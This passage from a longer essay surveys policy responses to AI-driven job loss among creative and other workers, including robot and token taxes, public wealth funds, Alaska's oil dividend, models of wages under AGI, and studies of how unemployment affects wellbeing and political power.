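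Suppose an animation studio can pay a designer $60,000 a year or spend $66,000 a year on a system that does the same work. If we treat the two tax rates as simple surcharges of 25% on her pay and 5% on the system, the designer costs $75,000 and the system $69,300. The studio saves $5,700 by replacing her, even though the system costs $6,000 more before tax.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best mix of taxes on capital and labour would raise employment by 4.02% and workers' share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. If that mix is politically impossible, smaller reforms could still raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%. In that case, Acemoglu and colleagues would add a tax on automation, because the last tasks that firms automate displace workers without adding much to output. The $310 image tool that saved clients only $10 a picture is an example of this kind of automation.

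The Tax Foundation, a think tank, replies that this leaves out any useful work people do after a machine takes over their old tasks. The essay *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* disputes that the bias exists. American law taxes capital too lightly compared with an ideal income tax, but too heavily compared with an ideal consumption tax, which would not tax savings. A robot's price also includes the pay of the engineers who built it, and the government has already taxed that pay, often at higher rates than the displaced workers paid. This last point seems stronger, because it narrows the gap in the studio's calculation whichever ideal we prefer.

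The bias probably matters little for illustrators. Even if the government stopped taxing an illustrator who charges $400 a picture, and she passed the whole saving on, her price would fall only to $320, compared with the $100 that clients in the earlier example pay with AI.

### A tax for one generation

In *Should Robots be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) ask whether a tax on robots can protect people who lose from automation, even if it reduces output somewhat. In their model, robots get cheaper over time, replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. Young people choose which kind of worker to become, and some find non-routine skills harder to acquire than others do. Existing routine workers in the model can't retrain, according to the economics site VoxEU.

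Under current taxes, inequality in the model rises enormously and routine workers become much worse off. A robot tax supports their wages by slowing the spread of robots. It also leaves firms without some useful machines, but a government may accept that loss if it can't identify routine workers and pay them directly. Once those workers have retired, the best tax is zero, because everyone still working chose an occupation knowing about robots, and a tax would only attract more people into the work that robots do. The New York printers' contract similarly protected the people already in the composing room and cost less as they retired.

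Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* derives formulas for the best tax on robots from evidence on how robots affect people at different levels of pay, rather than from one imagined economy. Given current American income taxes, the best rate is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. The paper also finds that the best rate may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, because a tax can only discourage additional robots, which may affect wages less than earlier ones did.

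If we treat the $20 image tool as a robot, a tax of 3.7% comes to 74 cents a picture. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients buy about 2,000 pictures, so the tax raises under $1,500 a year, compared with the $240,000 the illustrators have lost.

In a newer model, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office and other "cognitive" workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. That could happen soon if AI keeps improving quickly. The Chinese actor Liu Yuzhan has already switched to driving deliveries.

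For creative workers, the case for ending the tax when the incumbents retire depends largely on whether newcomers can choose a safer occupation. Young women who might have become telephone operators could become typists instead, because offices were hiring. If AI takes over typing, drawing and accounting together, a 19-year-old can't avoid it by choosing a different career, and the case for ending the tax becomes much weaker. But the tax helps workers only while automation is partial. Once a studio generates its whole cast, the tax can't support actors' wages unless it is high enough to make the studio film people again.

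### Public money when wages shrink

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. If AI moved income from workers to the owners of machines on a large scale, governments would lose revenue just as more people needed help. In their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), they work out the most that a tax on wages can raise:

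largest revenue ÷ output = workers' share ÷ (1 + e × workers' share)

Here e measures how readily people work less when a tax cuts their take-home pay. If e is 0.5, a 1% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 0.5%. The results are then:

| Workers' share of output | Tax rate that raises most | Largest revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

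American taxes together raise about 25% of output. If workers' share of output fell to 30%, the government would have to take about 83% of wages to raise that much from wages alone. Output might grow so fast that wages still rose in dollars, as Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge, but pensions and benefits would probably have to rise with everyone else's income.

They recommend relying more on consumption taxes. A person with $125 who faces a 25% sales tax buys $100 of goods and pays $25 in tax, whether the money came from a wage or an inheritance. The tax therefore falls on existing wealth as well as pay, and it doesn't penalise saving as long as the rate stays the same. On its own, it would burden the poor heavily, because they spend most of what they have. Combined with an equal payment to everyone, it redistributes from people who spend a lot to people who spend little.

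For now, Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxing robots or computing power, because that would discourage useful investment. They would tax AI services bought by consumers but not those bought by businesses. That may be good tax design, but a magazine that replaced its illustrators with AI would pay no tax on the pictures, so the tax would do nothing to keep the illustrators in work. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, and this advice suits AI companies, although it follows from a standard result in tax theory. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, opposes all special AI taxes but also wants to shift towards taxing consumption.

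### Alaska's dividend

Korinek and Lockwood also suggest public wealth funds that buy shares in AI companies. Alaska has a similar fund, financed by oil. Since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend, usually one or two thousand dollars.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested whether the dividend made Alaskans work less. Because no other state is quite like Alaska, they compared it with a weighted combination of states whose workforce had resembled Alaska's before the payments began. The dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

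In the OpenResearch trial, by contrast, people who received cash worked somewhat less. Spending may explain the difference. Jones and Marinescu's results are consistent with the dividend having boosted Alaska's economy. When a whole state gets money, its shops and restaurants need more staff, which offsets the people who choose to work less. A trial that pays a thousand scattered people can't produce that effect. A national scheme might not either, because its money would come from taxes that reduce spending elsewhere, while Alaska's came from oil.

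Alaska's dividend is permanent and reaches everyone, which no trial has managed. But it is far too small to live on, so it provides only weak evidence about what people would do with a full income. Everyone also gets the same amount, so an illustrator who loses all her clients receives no more than anyone else.

### What a payment to everyone would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to each of 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output. Since consumption is about two thirds of output, a sales tax of around 15%, on top of existing taxes, would cover it. Anyone who spent less than $80,000 a year would receive more than they paid in the new tax.

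A wealth fund would need to be enormous to do the same:

| Source of money | Yearly total | Per adult, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month for every adult | $3.1 trillion | $12,000 |
| A $7 trillion fund paying 5% | $350 billion | $1,346 |
| All 2025 federal tax breaks for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia | $75 billion | $288 |
| A $1 trillion fund paying 4% | $40 billion | $154 |
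| A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion, paying 4% | $2 billion | $8 |

A fund paying 4% would need $78 trillion to give everyone $1,000 a month. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) gives the figure for tax breaks, which overstates what the government could collect because the companies would rearrange their finances if it ended the breaks.

The same sums go much further when only people who have lost work receive them. The storyboard artist in the earlier example loses $15,000 a year. If the government paid that much for each of the 200,000 creative jobs that America lost in four years, it would spend $3 billion a year. A fund paying 4% a year could cover this indefinitely if it held $75 billion, which is as much as the five companies received in tax breaks in 2025 alone. The job count leaves out most freelancers. Even so, the difficulty in compensating displaced creative workers lies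 mostly in identifying them and deciding to pay, and finding the money is a much smaller problem.

### Charges on AI use

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to adopt before they have decided what it is for. The proposals support their complaint. Many would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models. Bramwell (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and other progressives have floated taxes on tokens and on the energy that data centres use. If AI causes mass unemployment, a bill described by Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* would spend the revenue from a token tax on building homes and infrastructure and on child care and elder care.

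Taxes on technology companies would finance Senator Mark Kelly's trust fund for workers, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden wants to limit tax benefits for new data centres and tax the centres to help the communities and workers they affect. In Britain, a think tank has proposed a tax on AI tokens to support the public finances (McElroy, 2026, *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*). The political scientist Ben Ansell wrote a paper on British tax reform that dealt mostly with larger matters, such as how to pay for public services if AI erodes the tax base. In *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (2026), he recalls that newspapers attacked him for a minor suggestion about working pensioners and ignored the rest.

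Unlike an ordinary tax on profits, a charge on use can raise revenue from unprofitable AI companies. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax, and that they already count tokens for billing. However, tokens measure how much people use AI, not how much work it replaces. An illustrator who uses an AI tool to keep up with her rivals would pay the tax, and so would a magazine that uses AI instead of hiring her.

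### Public shares in AI companies

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026) reports that the resulting fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and that its first yearly dividend, at 5%, would pay $1,000 to everyone in the country, including children. The New York artists received that amount each month. The government would also get voting rights and board seats. Congress's research service has warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

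OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a much smaller version, in which an American wealth fund would receive 5% of OpenAI's shares (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake*, 2026, citing the *Financial Times*). President Trump told reporters in June that the public might receive parts of AI companies, but he had published no details by July (Al-Eqtisadiah, *ترمب يلمح لإنشاء صندوق سيادي للاستثمار بشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want a public shareholder to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits.

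Shares have an advantage over a fixed tax when nobody knows how much AI will change the economy. If AI disappoints, the public gets little, but if it replaces much of the workforce, the dividend grows as wages shrink. The blogger Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are unlike the oil industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. Oil stays where it is and can usually be sold. An AI company's value depends on its staff and on investors' expectations, and could collapse if a rival made a better model.

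A government that owned half of these companies would also profit when they replaced workers. It might hesitate to protect illustrators' copyright or enforce actors' rights over their digital copies, because either would reduce the dividend. Under the Sanders bill, an independent commission could block company decisions that hurt the public. But its members would have to decide whether replacing an animator to make a cheaper cartoon hurts the public or helps it.

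### Defining and locating what to tax

A tax on automation has to define automation, and critics have long doubted that anyone can do this well, according to the survey *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Image generators and photo-editing software that removes backgrounds both save hours of an assistant's time. If a law taxed only the generators, software companies would avoid the tax by building them into editing programs. Officials could instead tax layoffs, which are easier to see, and Ramzanali lists this among his options. But this tax would miss freelancers whom a magazine stops commissioning, since they aren't laid off.

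Companies can also move to avoid a tax. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* warns that badly designed taxes drive data centres elsewhere, and some governments are competing to attract them. *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers* (Sangeetha G, 2026) reports that India has promised a 21-year tax holiday to companies that use its data centres. David Ricardo worried in 1821 that a country which held back machinery would lose its capital to other countries. A charge at the point of sale is harder to escape, because a company can move its computers much more easily than its customers. Lucas Irwin of Oxford defends such a charge in INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*.

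At the International Monetary Fund's meetings in October, economists debated whether to tax AI to slow the replacement of workers. Such a tax might protect some jobs but would also delay gains in productivity and wages, according to Bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026). Another worry was that AI profits would go to companies in only a few countries.

National wealth funds would do nothing about this. Americans would receive the whole dividend from Sanders's fund, although the companies in it earn money worldwide and trained their models on work from many countries. If the $350 billion were shared among all eight billion people, each would get about $44. A charge on AI services would let any country tax its own users, which would help Britain or India. It would do much less for Bangladesh's freelance designers, because many of their clients live abroad, like those of the Manila illustrators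 discussed earlier.

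## If paid work became redundant: models and studies of life without a job

Taxes and public funds would have to do far more if machines took over so much work that employers no longer needed most people. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted something close to this by 2030. He expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold, and people to share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He thought most people would need some work to be content, and that three hours a day would be enough.

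Keynes was right about output, which has grown roughly four- to sixfold per person in Britain and the United States since 1930. But the average British working week has fallen by only 13 hours, from 45 to 32, according to AIER, an American think tank. Keynes expected it to fall by about 30.

### Where the free time went

Much of the free time people have gained doesn't show up in weekly hours at work. The Adam Smith Institute's *Nothing makes sense about working hours without household labour* cites an estimate that running a home took 60 hours a week around 1930 and takes 15 today. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, calculates that the time a British person could expect to spend on leisure and housework over a lifetime rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, more than Keynes would have expected. Much of the increase comes in retirement, because people live longer. They have to save for those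 years while they work, which is one reason they can't manage on fifteen hours a week.

Other explanations concern why people with jobs still work so much. Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, argues in Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* that hours stopped falling in the 1980s, when the well-off began to take most of the gains from higher productivity. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, points out that jobs also became more pleasant. The economist Robert Gordon classes farming, manual labour and domestic service as disagreeable work, and the share of American jobs in his disagreeable group fell from 47% in 1910 to 3% by 2009. People also want things that did not exist in 1930, and many want to live at least as well as their neighbours.

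Skidelsky's explanation fits the distributional claim best, but it is incomplete. If people worked long hours only because they were short of money, the best-paid would work least, but in America they tend to work the longest. A fairer division of the gains would probably have shortened the working week, though perhaps not to fifteen hours.

### What machines would leave for people to do

Keynes assumed that employers would still need people for something. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as machines take over more tasks, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can.

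Korinek and Suh's model begins with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of human labour. If every task needs the same effort, people can do about 18% of the work. While more than 18% of tasks need a person, workers are scarce and employers pay well for them. If machines can do 90% of tasks, there are too many workers for the 10% that still need a person. Some of them have to do work that a machine could also do, and they earn only what the machine would cost. Competition brings everyone else's pay down to the same level, which with these figures is nearly two thirds below the starting wage.

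Building more machines can reverse the fall in wages. If machinery doubled, people could cover just under 10% of the work, and labor would be scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise along with output |
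| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| AGI in five years | All tasks within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | They collapse, then recover from about the ninth year |

If minerals or land also limit production in the first scenario, wages peak after about ten years and workers stop being scarce after 25. Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society keeps for people even though machines could do them. Enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even after full automation became possible. But a law reserving them for people restricts the machines, so it doesn't count as sharing the gains from automation.

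In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any useful work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates essential work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing (such as producing energy and food), from work that need not expand (such as arts and crafts, literature and design). In his model, machines eventually do all the essential work, but may leave some of the rest to people because the computing power is more useful elsewhere.

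In Restrepo's model, an illustrator could therefore keep her job, but her pay could not exceed the cost of the computing needed to reproduce her work. If reproducing an hour of it costs $15, no client will pay her $20. As computing power grows, output grows with it while wages stay under this ceiling, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, since they could always set up a zone without it and work as they did before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation at all, and that workers might still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, wages after full automation are the same as in an economy with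 no machines, but both are nearly two thirds below the wage at the model's start. Restrepo acknowledges that his zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing can replace every kind of work. People watch athletes partly because a human being is struggling, and the same may be true of some art.

As long as automation stays partial, average pay may well rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that this would happen if the United States automated further, although wages in some sectors could drop. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar result when AI complements workers, but finds that wages fall when AI can replace them perfectly.

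### How soon?

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (December 2023), Korinek gave each of three scenarios a probability of more than 10%: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects something close to the fastest of these. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming that nobody deliberately slows its development. They revised their forecast mainly because the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. METR's estimate is rough, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

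Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, for instance, clinical trials will still take years. They also doubt that success on easily checked tasks carries over to open-ended ones, because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote for them.

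The two forecasts are partly about different things, because a machine may be able to do a job for years before employers use it. That delay may be short for creative work. A magazine editor can use an AI picture without the regulatory approval and new procedures that a hospital needs before it can rely on AI. Chinese producers moved most of their short dramas to AI within about a year. Creative workers could therefore lose most of their paid work while most other people, such as nurses and electricians, still have jobs.

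### What people lose without a job

Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna, depended on a textile factory that closed around the start of the Great Depression. In the winter of 1931–32 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a study of its 478 families, about three quarters of whom lived on unemployment payments. The villagers did less than before, even though they had more free time. Library loans fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging. The researchers timed people in the main street and found that the men walked slowly and kept stopping, while the women, who still had homes to run, did not. Men who wrote down how they had spent the day could account for very little of it.

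The villagers were also poor, and families with less money were in lower spirits. Families the researchers called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult, and those they called apathetic had 19. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, a status and something to do. The Marienthal study can't show how much each of these matters, because the villagers lost them all at the same time as their wages.

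Later studies better separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income. In a 1998 study, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men over several years and found that losing a job reduced their satisfaction with life by far more than the lost income could explain. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser reviewed more than 300 studies in 2009 and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those with jobs. The gap was smaller in countries with more equal incomes and better unemployment protection, which gives some support to the claim that the harm of joblessness is a distributional problem.

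Retirement offers a useful comparison because retired people don't have jobs either. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that when long-term unemployed Germans retired, their satisfaction with life rose sharply, although their days changed little. Satisfaction hardly changed among people who retired straight from a job. The difference probably arises because society expects a 58-year-old to work but not a pensioner. Similarly, Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployed men in Britain felt less bad if more people around them were also out of work.

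These results suggest that much of the harm comes from being out of work when others are not. If nobody had a job, that harm might fade, though the belief that adults should work could easily outlast the jobs. Nearly everyone in Marienthal was unemployed, and the villagers still became apathetic.

People seem to need surprisingly little paid work to get the routine and social contact that a job provides. Daiga Kamerāde, Brendan Burchell and colleagues reported in 2019 that British people who moved into jobs of up to eight hours a week had a markedly lower risk of mental health problems, and that longer hours brought no clear further benefit. Eight hours is about half the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted.

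Lottery winners can show what people do when they no longer need a wage but can keep their jobs. Richard Arvey and colleagues surveyed 117 Ohio winners for a 2004 paper and found that about 85% had kept working. Swedish winners of large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later and earned only a little less than before, according to Erik Lindqvist and colleagues in 2020. People who could afford to stop working mostly chose to continue, which is a problem for the free-time version of the distributional claim. But winners live among people who work, and their friends are busy during working hours. No society has ever had secure incomes and no jobs, so no study can show how people in one would feel.

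### Life after work

Some writers think a society without paid work could be better than ours. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, so we should welcome its end. He worries more about machines taking over science, art and moral problem-solving, because people would then have fewer ways to achieve anything. He proposes that people build their lives around games, crafts and virtual worlds, where they can choose their own challenges. Millions of people still play chess, for example, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

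In *A World Without Work* (2020), the economist Daniel Susskind expects demand for human work to decline gradually. He wants the state to tax those who own the valuable capital and pay everyone else a basic income, on condition that they contribute to their community. He thinks an unconditional payment would divide people who contribute from people who don't.

Restrepo raises the main difficulty for both Danaher and Susskind. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the world he models "we would not be missed". Danaher can reply that nobody needs chess players and they don't seem to mind, but chess players have opponents, and many illustrators want readers more than a difficult hobby. Susskind's condition is meant to keep people useful, but it will work only for tasks that a person does better than a machine, which might include visiting a lonely neighbour.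 Painting a mural that a machine could have designed is more like the commission that the illustrator on full pay knows to be a kindness.

Thompson and colleagues add that people may care more about creative and interesting work as their basic needs are met, so full automation would remove that work when they wanted it most. Artists in the cash trials used the money to make more art, which gives this some support.

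### Who would pay people nobody needs?

Even if life without work could be good, someone would have to keep paying for it. In the past, workers could demand a share because employers and governments needed them. The political scientist Boix argues that industrialisation helped bring about mass politics, and perhaps modern democracy. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* adds that factories brought workers together, which made strikes easier, while states came to depend on ordinary people's taxes and willingness to fight. It suggests that this probably gave citizens an unusual amount of power by historical standards. According to *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, people whose work AI can do more cheaply have no bargaining power.

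This fits the dockers, who got money while they could still close the ports, and the theatre musicians, who got almost nothing after cinemas no longer needed them.

The objection is especially awkward because workers would have lost the power to insist on compensation by the time it became cheap. Korinek points out that replacing scarce workers with plentiful machines causes both the fall in wages and the jump in output, so it should be possible to compensate people. Suppose wages make up 66% of output, as at the start of Korinek and Suh's model, and output then grows by 18% a year, the model's long-run rate after full automation. After ten years, output would be 5.2 times as large, and the owners of the machines could pay everyone's old wages in full with about 13% of it.

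Voting has worked for pensioners, but it might work less well for people without jobs. Most voters expect to be pensioners one day, and many pensioners feel they have already paid for what they receive. The owners of AI companies might expect nothing in return for paying the jobless, and they could use their wealth to influence elections and laws. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, warn of this influence, and *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that heavy investment in AI has already given technology companies more reason to seek control over their regulators.

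Still, it is far from certain that democracy depends on scarce labour. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* concedes that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. Norway's government receives a great deal of money from oil, which takes few workers to produce, and its citizens have kept their votes and their share of the money.

Another reply is to settle the matter early, while employers still need people, as the dockers did. For example, the public could receive shares in AI companies now instead of a promise of payments later. Promised payments are easy to cut. When Alaska's oil revenue fell, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Shares people own outright would be harder to take, because seizing them would alarm other shareholders. But people who are short of money tend to sell. Russia gave its citizens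 vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to the investors who ended up owning the companies.
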